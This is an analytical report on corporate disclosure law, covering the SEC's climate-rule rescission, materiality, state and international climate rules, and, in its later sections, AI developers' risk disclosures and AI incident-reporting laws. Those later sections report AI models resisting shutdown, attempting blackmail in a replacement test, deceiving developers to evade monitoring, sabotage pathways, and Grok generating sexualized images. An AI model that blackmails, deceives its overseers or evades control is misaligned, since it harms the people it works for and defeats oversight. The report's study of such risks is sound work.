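Most of the 2024 rule's requirements applied only to material information. The SEC now says this limit would have done little to reduce companies' work, because they would have had to do much of it before they could tell whether the information was material. For emissions, a company would have had to decide which operations to include, choose a measurement method and calculate the total. In 2024 the SEC estimated that emissions disclosure would cost $151,000 in the first year and $67,000 a year after that, but it did not separately estimate the cost of judging materiality.

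This objection is much the same as Uyeda's in 2024. It is right for companies near the borderline but not for those that can rely on a rough estimate.

The SEC also argues that the rule required too many overlapping judgments, including separate ones on a company's climate risks, targets and carbon price. It says companies afraid of judging wrongly would disclose immaterial information to be safe. Dewey responds that the SEC is rejecting a largely materiality-based rule on materiality grounds. Both descriptions are accurate, because the rule's materiality qualifiers limited what a company had to publish but not how many judgments it had to make.

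The SEC also cites the 1% thresholds for severe weather costs as evidence that the rule went beyond material information. But one of the SEC's existing rules has a lower threshold. A company must disclose certain environmental proceedings involving a government if the amount reaches $300,000 or a different threshold that the company chooses, which cannot exceed $1 million or 1% of its current assets, whichever is less. A company with $10 billion of current assets can therefore set its threshold no higher than $1 million, or 0.01% of those assets. The SEC adopted these figures in 2020 and still describes them as a way of finding material proceedings.

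### The $4.9 billion saving

The SEC estimates that rescinding the rule would save companies about $4.9 billion a year over ten years. This figure combines one-time savings of about $7.9 billion with annual savings that rise as more of the rule's deadlines pass. The table breaks down the annual savings in the tenth year, using the SEC's figures for the number of companies and the savings per company.

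| Group | Companies | Annual saving per company | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filers | 2,348 | $960,919 | $2.26 billion | 41% |
| Accelerated filers that had to report material emissions | 541 | $855,549 | $0.46 billion | 8% |
| Smaller and recently listed companies | 3,877 | $732,687 | $2.84 billion | 51% |

More than half of the saving comes from smaller and recently listed companies, for which the estimate is least convincing. The SEC assumed that every company in a group would save the same amount, though it acknowledges that actual savings could vary significantly. A small company with no climate target or carbon price would have had nothing to disclose on those subjects, and only a third of annual reports from the smallest filers mention climate change or greenhouse gases. When a commenter estimated the cost of the 2023 cyber rule in a similar way, the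 SEC objected that few companies would bear the full cost.

The $4.9 billion also excludes the cost to investors. The SEC acknowledges that some would find it harder to value companies without the rule, but says it could not quantify that cost. Dewey criticizes this omission and notes that companies already collecting climate data would save less. About 55% of large accelerated filers reported some emissions for 2023.

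A partial rescission could have achieved most of the saving. The climate disclosures in the financial statements, including the note on severe weather, account for $395,138 of each company's annual cost. Dropping those disclosures for everyone and exempting the smaller companies from the rest of the rule would have removed about 72% of the annual cost in the tenth year. Large companies would still have had to describe their material climate risks and report material emissions. The SEC considered a partial rescission but rejected it because it believes it lacks authority for any part of the rule and that the parts make little sense separately. Dewey thinks the SEC gave alternatives too little attention and that a court might overturn the rescission as a result.

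### Who should pay for the information

The SEC says that shareholders as a whole should not have to "subsidize" the demands of investors who focus on climate change. It says companies that want to attract those investors can disclose the information voluntarily, and investors who want more can pay to collect it.

That objection is reasonable for a rule that serves a few specialist funds but less convincing here, because the 2022 proposal's supporters included asset managers that hold shares in nearly every large American company. Those investors said they could not compare climate information between companies, and Dewey argues that the SEC has not explained why this problem has become less serious.

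The SEC answers that the rule would not have made the information very comparable either. Companies could choose how to measure emissions and had to judge for themselves which weather events were severe. That is a weakness of the rule, but it could also be a reason to make the definitions stricter.

Voluntary reporting has been very uneven. More than 90% of S&P 500 companies disclosed emissions from their own operations in 2024, but only about 1% of smaller reporting companies and emerging growth companies disclosed any emissions for 2022. Some of the smaller companies' emissions are probably immaterial, but investors cannot easily tell which.

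### What the narrow reading would mean for the next emerging risk

Dewey warns that the SEC's reading would limit its ability to respond to any new risk, and suggests that the SEC is trying to constrain future administrations. The SEC's two conditions would be hard to meet together. A new rule would have to require information similar to what Congress listed in the 1930s, but not information that existing rules already produce. Opponents could argue that MD&A already covers a company's costs and results, and that any other information is not comparable to what Congress listed.

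The table applies the SEC's arguments to four requirements that a future commission might consider for accidents involving AI.

| Possible requirement | Likely objection |
|---|---|
| Describe material losses from AI accidents | MD&A and the financial statements already cover them |
| Describe how the board oversees AI safety | State law governs how boards run companies |
| Publish the results of safety tests | They are too unlike the items Congress listed |
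| Report a material accident within four business days | Other risks have no such deadline |

The last requirement would probably have the best chance. Congress told the SEC to keep companies' information "reasonably current", and a deadline mostly affects when investors learn of a material event. But the rule would single out one kind of risk, which the SEC now regards as bad policy.

Like the climate rule, Item 106 of the SEC's existing cyber rules, which requires an annual description of cyber risk management, focuses on one type of risk and makes nearly every company check whether it has something to disclose. The SEC says that its specialized rules, such as those for mergers and for oil and gas producers, do neither, and it uses this contrast to show how unusual the climate rule was. The proposed rescission would not change Item 106, but a company challenging that item in court could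 quote the SEC's reasoning.

A commission that accepted the narrow reading could still issue guidance, because explaining how existing rules apply does not require the power to add new ones. The Year 2000 release shows that guidance can be demanding. In the proposal, the SEC praises its 2010 climate guidance and asks whether to update it. Congress could also order a rule on a particular risk, as it has for some corporate governance matters.

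### The review of Regulation S-K

The SEC is applying the same view of materiality to the rest of its disclosure rules. According to A&O Shearman, its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants the rules to require only information that is financially material and useful for investment decisions. Part of his aim is to persuade more companies to go public. The United States has about 4,700 exchange-listed companies, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997.

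Risk factors are an obvious place to cut, because companies list so many. The SEC already tells companies to concentrate on the "most significant" or "principal" ones. Its May 2026 proposal on filer status would exempt many companies from listing risk factors. It would raise the threshold for the fullest disclosure requirements from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly held shares and give newly public companies at least five years of lighter requirements. The SEC estimates that 81% of reporting companies would fall below the new threshold.

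This undermines the SEC's claim that existing rules already cover climate risk, because the risk factor requirement is one of the main rules it relies on. Companies can also use risk factors to describe dangers too unlikely for MD&A. Without that requirement, a company worth $1.5 billion might not have to mention a 2% annual chance of a ruinous hurricane anywhere in its annual report.

The SEC still sees a place for fixed thresholds. Goodwin's *SEC Releases Highly Anticipated Proposal To Reform Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the SEC proposed to make its executive pay rules "more principles-based and materiality-driven". Yet companies would still have to disclose an executive's perks, such as personal flights on the company jet, once they exceeded $150,000, up from $10,000 now. At a company that earns $500 million a year, $150,000 is 0.03%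 of profit. Investors care about perks mainly because they show how managers treat the company's money, so the SEC evidently accepts that a financially trivial amount can be worth disclosing.

In September the SEC also proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which lets shareholders place proposals in a company's proxy statement. It again argued that it had never had the authority for the rule. If so, it has presumably lacked that authority for much of the rule's almost 85-year history, as A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) points out. Shareholders can use these proposals to ask a company for information about climate change or other risks. The SEC is therefore relying on investors to get climate information directly from companies while proposing to remove one way they can do this.

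Lawyers expect some of the final rules in early 2027. A later administration could reverse them, and A&O Shearman calls their durability "far from assured".

### California's laws and the First Amendment

California replaced materiality with a revenue threshold in two laws that cover both public and private companies. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 emissions from 2027. SB 261 would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their climate-related financial risks every two years.

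Business groups sued in 2024, arguing among other things that the laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. A trial court refused to block the laws in August 2025, but the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 that November while it considered an appeal, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The Ninth Circuit ruled two to one on the appeal on November 9, 2026.

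| Requirement | How the court classified it | Standard it applied | Result for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Commercial speech | Intermediate scrutiny | Companies must report |
| Scope 3 emissions | Noncommercial speech | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risks | Noncommercial speech | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |

Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must fit an important government purpose reasonably well. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling purpose and a much closer fit, and few laws survive it. The court treated a company's own emissions as facts relevant to its operations and its investors. It considered Scope 3 emissions too distant from the company's own business because they come from independent suppliers and customers. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026)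 explains that the court objected to SB 261 because companies would have to make predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgments. The dissenting judge would have blocked SB 253 entirely, reasoning that emissions figures do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

The ruling makes it easier for a state to require a measurement than an assessment of risk, although investors may need the assessment more. They cannot judge from a total of 2 million tons of carbon dioxide whether a company's factory is likely to flood. The SEC's MD&A rules also require predictions, so a company might make the same argument against them. The SEC would have a better defence than California, because MD&A covers only matters material to the company and appears in documents written for people who trade its securities.

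The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, 2026, the day after the ruling. Regulators allowed companies to send a letter of explanation instead if they had not been collecting emissions data or planning to collect it in December 2024, according to Mondaq. The case has returned to the trial court, which must decide whether it can strike the Scope 3 requirement and leave the rest of SB 253 in force. Similar bills were pending in New Jersey, New York and Illinois at the end of August.

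### The international standard

The International Sustainability Standards Board issued its climate standard, IFRS S2, in June 2023. It binds companies only where national authorities adopt it. Several countries, including Australia, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom, announced plans to adopt it or draw on it.

IFRS S2 uses financial materiality, as the SEC does, but it includes Scope 3 emissions, which the SEC dropped from its 2024 rule. The International Sustainability Standards Board, which issued IFRS S2, evidently believed that a detailed list of climate disclosures could serve investors' financial interests. In December 2025 the board relaxed some of the Scope 3 requirements to reduce cost and complexity, and said this would not make the information significantly less useful. The board kept the standard and most of its detail, so the change is better evidence that Scope 3 emissions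 are difficult to measure than that prescriptive climate rules do not work, which is what the SEC cites it to show.

The United Kingdom has since retreated further, dropping a plan to make listed companies follow the British version of IFRS S2. Cyprus Mail's *Britain’s financial regulator scales back corporate climate rules* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority proposed the requirement in January 2026 and had abandoned it by early October, after companies complained about the cost. Companies may continue to "comply or explain", which means they either make the recommended disclosures or tell investors why they have not. The regulator found that 92% of the 350 largest listed companies complied with an older set of climate recommendations in their 2025 reports. Because companies must explain what they leave out, investors can at least see that a disclosure is missing, which they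 often cannot do under a materiality qualifier.

### Double materiality in the European Union

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive uses double materiality, which requires a company to report both how environmental and social problems affect its finances and how it affects people and the environment. If a chemical company pollutes a river but expects no fines, lawsuits or lost customers, it could reasonably leave the pollution out of its annual report under financial materiality. Under double materiality, it would have to report the pollution if it were serious.

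The EU delayed the directive's deadlines in April 2025, and in February 2026 it removed around 80% of the companies the directive had covered. Those still covered must apply double materiality. The SEC treats these cuts as a warning against prescriptive rules, but Dewey points out that the remaining European requirements are, in many respects, more demanding than the SEC's 2024 rule.

Under double materiality, a company still has to judge harms that may never happen. The detailed European standards, as first adopted in 2023, required companies to consider the severity and likelihood of a possible harm, and to give priority to severity if the harm threatened human rights. The SEC's known trends test, by contrast, puts likelihood first.

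## What AI developers tell investors about safety, 2023 to 2026

The SEC has no disclosure rule specific to AI safety, so companies that build or use AI apply the general materiality standard to it, as they did to cyberattacks before 2023. For most of this period, investors learned little from this about the most capable models, because the companies training them were either private or large businesses with many other activities. In June 2026, SpaceX, which included the AI developer xAI, went public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November.

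### AI in annual reports

In October 2025 the Conference Board, a business research group, reported that 72% of S&P 500 companies had disclosed at least one material AI risk that year, up from 12% in 2023. The most common risk was reputational damage, which 38% of the companies named, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Most of these companies use AI that others developed. A retailer whose chatbot insults a customer has a reputational problem but knows little about how the underlying model behaves in safety tests.

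The large developers began warning investors earlier, and their warnings were also broad. In their annual reports for 2018, Microsoft wrote that AI algorithms might be flawed and data might be biased, and Alphabet wrote that AI could raise new ethical, technological and legal challenges. Meta's report for 2023 lists misinformation, bias, toxicity and defamation among its AI risks. These companies describe more specific dangers in other documents. In a framework published in February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack if the company could not reduce the risk.

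Company size explains part of the difference. An AI accident that cost $1 billion would equal about 6% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but less than 1% of Alphabet's, which now exceeds $100 billion a quarter. Alphabet could more easily call the accident immaterial, although it would be just as dangerous to the public.

### Overstated claims and a proposal for new rules

The SEC's early AI cases involved companies that overstated what their technology could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI capabilities they did not have. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system. The company had said the system removed the need for people to take orders, but most orders still required human help.

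That April the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private start-up that had raised more than $42 million for a shopping app. He had told investors that AI completed the purchases, but contractors were making them by hand. The case shows that the antifraud rules apply to a private AI company once it raises money.

In each of these cases, the SEC could compare a claim with what the product did at the time. The SEC would have much more difficulty proving that a developer had understated the chance of an accident that has not happened.

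In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins replied that the existing principles-based rules covered material effects of AI and that the SEC should resist writing detailed requirements for each new development. The committee's proposal was mostly about how companies use AI, so a developer could have complied with it without describing any safety tests.

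### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, so investors had 24 days to read it before the company's shares began trading on November 19.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28%, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. The section is long partly because buyers in a public offering can sue over omissions under section 11. The 1995 safe harbor for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings, so a company going public depends on specific warnings to defend its optimistic statements.

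Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that it tries to reduce such risks but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). An earlier Semafor article, *How do you price the end of the world?*, included a similar mock risk factor, which offered "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring down civilization.

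The passages on misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, are more concrete. Anthropic warned that models could resist shutdown, use blackmail to stay in operation, or gain access to other companies' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also relies on its models to help develop new ones, so a flaw could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models might arrive faster than the company can test them.

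Anthropic named weapons, fraud, violence and cyberattacks as types of misuse. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that people may get around its safeguards, that the safeguards may be out of date, and that someone may disable them by accident. The company verifies customers more or less thoroughly depending on how they access its models.

An accident at a competitor could also hurt Anthropic by provoking a public backlash and strict regulation of the whole industry. The warning is sensible because investors who trust Anthropic's own precautions might otherwise overlook this risk.

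The company also said that its decisions about whether to release a model are judgement calls that it may get wrong. It said some capabilities might be discovered only after release, which could force it to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company had said it did not plan to release a more powerful internal model, which it called Model 2.

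### How far the warnings go

Before Anthropic's filing appeared, The State of AI predicted that the company's lawyers would translate catastrophic risk into regulation, reputation and liability, the kinds of harm that risk factors usually describe. The prediction was about half right, because Anthropic wrote openly about existential risk but repeatedly connected safety problems to the phrase "could adversely affect our business". Since risk factors are meant to describe harm to the business, the filing gives more detail on how a disaster might affect the company's shares than on how it might affect other people.

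In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi objects that existential risk appears only briefly in the filing and that Anthropic treats misalignment mostly as a routine problem. In thezvi's view, the company wanted to sound as normal as possible, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The criticism has some force, but almost any subject would look brief in such a long list of risk factors, which also covers chip supplies, regulation and, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the Pentagon and the chief executive's reputation.

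The word "could" is a bigger weakness because it covers such a wide range of probabilities. An investor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and one who puts it at 10% can both agree with the warning. Semafor reported that an Anthropic employee had publicly gone above the higher figure, putting the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. A company can't be expected to publish every employee's estimate, but investors would learn more from hearing that its own experts disagree widely than from a statement that the risk exists.

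By contrast, Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 puts its spending commitments at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors can compare the $69.8 billion with the $131.8 billion that Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments, but nobody can similarly calculate what it would cost if a model evaded its safeguards.

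A known safety problem that is likely to affect results belongs in MD&A. A decision to withhold a finished model may well qualify. Managers already know about the decision, so they only have to judge whether a material effect is reasonably likely. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. If a withheld model would have raised revenue by a hypothetical 5%, it would have brought in about $850 million before the cost of running it, which is more than the entire operating loss. The company could fairly answer that it loses no revenue by withholding a model too dangerous to sell, but investors would still want to know whether safety problems were likely to delay the next model too.

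### SpaceX and Grok

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which produced a flood of sexualized images of women and children in late 2025 and early 2026. One group of researchers estimated that there were about 3 million, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access*. SpaceX therefore had to describe an AI safety failure that had already happened.

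SpaceX stated several consequences as facts in its amended registration statement (*S-1/A*) of June 1, 2026. Regulators and law enforcement authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating, people had filed proposed class actions, and the Irish privacy regulator had opened a large inquiry in February. SpaceX also warned that it might lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past".

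SpaceX was more careful about the images themselves, referring to "allegations" that people had used its products to create them. In a separate passage on Grok's less restricted "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, it listed "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" as a heightened risk. Investors could learn from these passages that SpaceX was in legal trouble, but not how many images Grok had made or whether the company's fixes were working. Reuters had found in February that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

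OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary, goes further than those passages and reports that SpaceX disclosed that Grok generated the images. It also reports that the company had reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses. The reserve is a stronger statement than anything in the risk factors because it implies a probable loss on the accounting scale, although $500 million is only about 0.03% of SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation in the offering.

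Misalignment gets much less space. "Sycophancy" and "AI deception" appear in a long list of legal and content risks, between toxicity and consumer protection. Much of the list closely resembles the one in Meta's 2023 report, which suggests that lawyers are already reusing the language. xAI had treated deception as measurable in its own safety framework of August 2025, which limited how often a model could lie in a particular test before release. The limit was generous, at just under half the time.

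SpaceX's description of its rockets shows what a more factual AI disclosure might look like. The company told investors that the Federal Aviation Administration had determined that several Starship test flights, including the twelfth, involved "mishaps", and that it could not resume flights until the agency was satisfied. Although SpaceX led the investigations, it could report a regulator's classification of the events and the consequence. It had no comparable federal finding to report about Grok, so it described investigations and allegations.

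Some shareholders thought SpaceX had left out too much about xAI. Four days after the shares began trading, SOC Investment Group told the SEC that the filing did not mention that xAI's co-founders had left after SpaceX bought the company in February (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). If the departures were widely known, SpaceX would have a defence, because news reports can put such facts into the total mix of information.

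### Facts and possibilities

The Ninth Circuit's decisions against Alphabet and Facebook made it risky for a company to describe an event as a possibility when it has already happened. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit. Both Anthropic and SpaceX reported some past events as facts.

| Subject | Company | How the company presented it |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers used Claude Code, a programming tool, against about 30 targets | Anthropic | As a fact, including that a few intrusions succeeded |
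| AI acting on its own causes unintended harm | Anthropic | As a possibility, with recent cybersecurity incidents as an example |
| Models resist shutdown or attempt blackmail | Anthropic | As a possibility |
| Investigations and lawsuits over Grok's images | SpaceX | As a fact |
| Loss of access to markets | SpaceX | As something that has happened and may happen again |
| Grok creates sexual images of people without their consent | SpaceX | As an allegation and a possibility |

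Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the Claude Code attacks, which it detected in September 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times) gives the attacks as an example of recent cybersecurity incidents.

Both companies were most definite about events that outsiders had caused or that were already public. The warning about blackmail is harder to judge. Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reported that the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one fictional test, in which it learned that another AI would replace it. An investor who reads only that models "could" do this might think nobody had seen it happen. But the test was artificial and designed to provoke bad behavior, so saying simply that Claude blackmails people would also be misleading. The clearest wording would give the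 result and explain the test.

The warning that someone might disable safeguards by accident raises a similar question. Anthropic had already let contractors hold 133 million chats with its models while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the cause was a mistake, a purely hypothetical warning would look much like those over which shareholders sued Alphabet and Facebook. Shareholders would still have to show that a reasonable investor would have cared about the lapse, which is less certain if it caused no harm.

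### The same companies' safety reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes specific ways a model might sabotage the company's work. It then argues from the model's training, its test results and experience with earlier models that the danger is limited. A reader who disagrees can identify the step in the argument they dispute.

The company also corrects these reports in detail. On April 7 Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it clarified that its staff had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system, against deliberate attacks. The difference could matter a lot to anyone relying on that monitoring, but a risk factor that says safeguards "may not be adequate" is true in either case.

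According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August report measures the expected total catastrophic harm from misaligned models and describes eight pathways by which it could occur. Two of them lead through other organizations, one through rival AI developers and one through major governments. Securities law does not measure this total, which includes harm whether or not Anthropic's shareholders lose anything.

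In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also published a review by one of its Claude models, which found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and revealed that senior staff had disagreed about the rating. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. Few companies would volunteer such a review in a document that investors can sue over.

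The reports also have gaps. Anthropic redacted an incident that the reviewing model rated among the most informative. Going public may make the company more cautious about what it publishes. Rule 10b-5 covers misleading statements to the market even outside SEC filings, and the fraud claim that survived longest against SolarWinds was about a page on its website. If Anthropic's shares fell after an accident, a shareholder could search the risk reports for reassuring statements that the company had reason to doubt. Under *Macquarie*, the company would often face less legal risk if it had said nothing. Securities law could therefore discourage Anthropic from publishing the most useful safety information it now releases.

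### What private companies can keep to themselves

OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) announced on June 8 that the company had filed a draft but might not go public for a while, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI could list as early as 2027. SEC policy lets a company keep a draft confidential until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Until OpenAI publishes its draft, outsiders can't compare the risk factors in it with the company's safety reports.

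Companies also give documents to private investors, but they choose who sees them. OpenAI told prospective investors that its key risks included its dependence on Microsoft and on computing power, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*. The company also mentioned chip supplies from Taiwan, litigation with xAI, and its structure as a public benefit corporation controlled by a foundation.

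Outsiders can learn something about a private developer from its partners' public filings. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026. Public companies have to describe large contracts and investments, so their filings are a good place to find out who supplies a developer's chips. They are a poor source on safety because even Amazon and Google, which each held Anthropic stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, don't have to report on Anthropic's safety tests unless the results are material to their own shareholders.

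Even public developers may soon have to tell investors less. If the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal on filer status, Anthropic and SpaceX, as newly public companies, may be able to leave risk factors out of their annual reports. They would probably keep some for legal protection, but they could drop any they found embarrassing.

### Harm to people who own no shares

Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, which limits what the *Basic* test can measure about a catastrophe. In the formula *p* × *M* / *V*, the loss *M* can't exceed the company's value *V*, so the result can't exceed the probability *p*, however much damage the event does to everyone else.

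At its offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. If there were a 0.1% chance of an AI accident that destroyed the company and did $20 trillion of damage to the public, the expected loss would be $20 billion for the public but only $1.1 billion for shareholders, or 0.1% of the company's value. If the accident did $2 trillion of damage instead, the public's expected loss would fall to $2 billion, but the shareholders' would stay the same. Under the known trends test, managers would probably call a 0.1% chance remote and leave the accident out of MD&A.

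If AI kills everyone, thezvi notes, Anthropic's stock and bonds perform identically. The same is true of every other investment, so the possibility of extinction gives a purely financial investor no reason to choose one over another. The State of AI suggests that a warning about extinction could be either "the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". But investors also want to stay alive, and the Supreme Court's definition of materiality covers how they vote as well as what they buy, so the warning is plainly important to them.

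Public shareholders have little voting power at Anthropic. The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. Shareholders who concluded from the risk factors that the company was moving too fast could sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. That duty applies to the directors' decisions and does not change what is material in an SEC filing. Delaware law requires the company to report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone who is harmed by a Claude model but owns no shares has no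 claim under it.

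## AI laws that set their own reporting thresholds, 2025 to 2026

US securities law measures an AI accident by its cost to the developer's shareholders. California, New York and the European Union instead require developers to report certain events because of the harm to other people, the half of double materiality that securities law leaves out. Most of the triggers are deaths, injuries or amounts of damage, so developers do not have to judge what a reasonable investor would consider important.

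### What California counts as an incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", those that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

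The law's central term is catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
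- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition specifies the magnitude of the harm, one of the two factors in the *Basic* test. For the other factor, probability, it relies on the words "foreseeable and material", which the legislature did not define. A developer that puts the yearly chance of such an accident at 0.1% can't tell from the text whether that is high enough to meet the definition.

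Under SB 53, a fall in share value does not count as property damage. If an accident destroyed $300 million of equipment and cut the developer's market value by $50 billion, the damage under the law would be $300 million, although shareholders would care mostly about the $50 billion.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
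- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the item on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. In the statute, this exclusion limits only the deception item, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes it as if it covered safety evaluations in general. A developer would still have to report a loss of control that injured someone during a test.

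The law sets no minimum severity for bodily injury. It requires a report when a runaway model breaks one person's arm, but not when one causes $900 million of damage without hurting anyone.

A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs to give only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to, whereas Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires companies to supply missing facts.

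The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no civil penalty under SB 53 if they don't.

### False statements and internal risk summaries

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, which the law requires them to publish.

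In SB 53, the legislature banned materially false statements by developers but did not specify to whom they must be material. Regulators, customers and people living near a data center might care about different things. Unlike Rule 10b-5, the ban does not require intent to deceive or recklessness. SB 53 excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can break the law. Because the ban applies wherever a statement appears, it could cover the risk factors in a developer's SEC filings.

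Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the rule on frameworks by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI rejected the allegation. A developer can defend itself more easily if its framework is ambiguous about when a safeguard applies, which gives companies some reason to write their frameworks vaguely.

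Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new or substantially modified model. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why. For models used only inside the company, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. This is one of the few rules that give a government regular information about unreleased models. But a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize, much as managers who have never looked for a hazard have no known trend to disclose. The framework requirement narrows this gap by making large developers describe how they assess the risks of internal use.

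### New York's shorter deadline

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then largely rewrote it to match California's law. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, which exclude losses in share value. The act applies to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

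A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred or learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. The second trigger stops a developer from delaying the deadline by putting off its determination. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor had mentioned only the first trigger.

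Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its reporting portal and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

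The amendment removed most near misses from the reporting requirement. According to Mondaq, the 2025 version covered events that suggested a model could cause critical harm, including unauthorized access to its weights and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Under the amended version, a developer whose weights are stolen generally does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt. The old wording would have been hard to apply, because AI agents often take small steps that nobody asked for, and a developer would have had to decide which of them suggested a risk of critical harm.

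### The European rules

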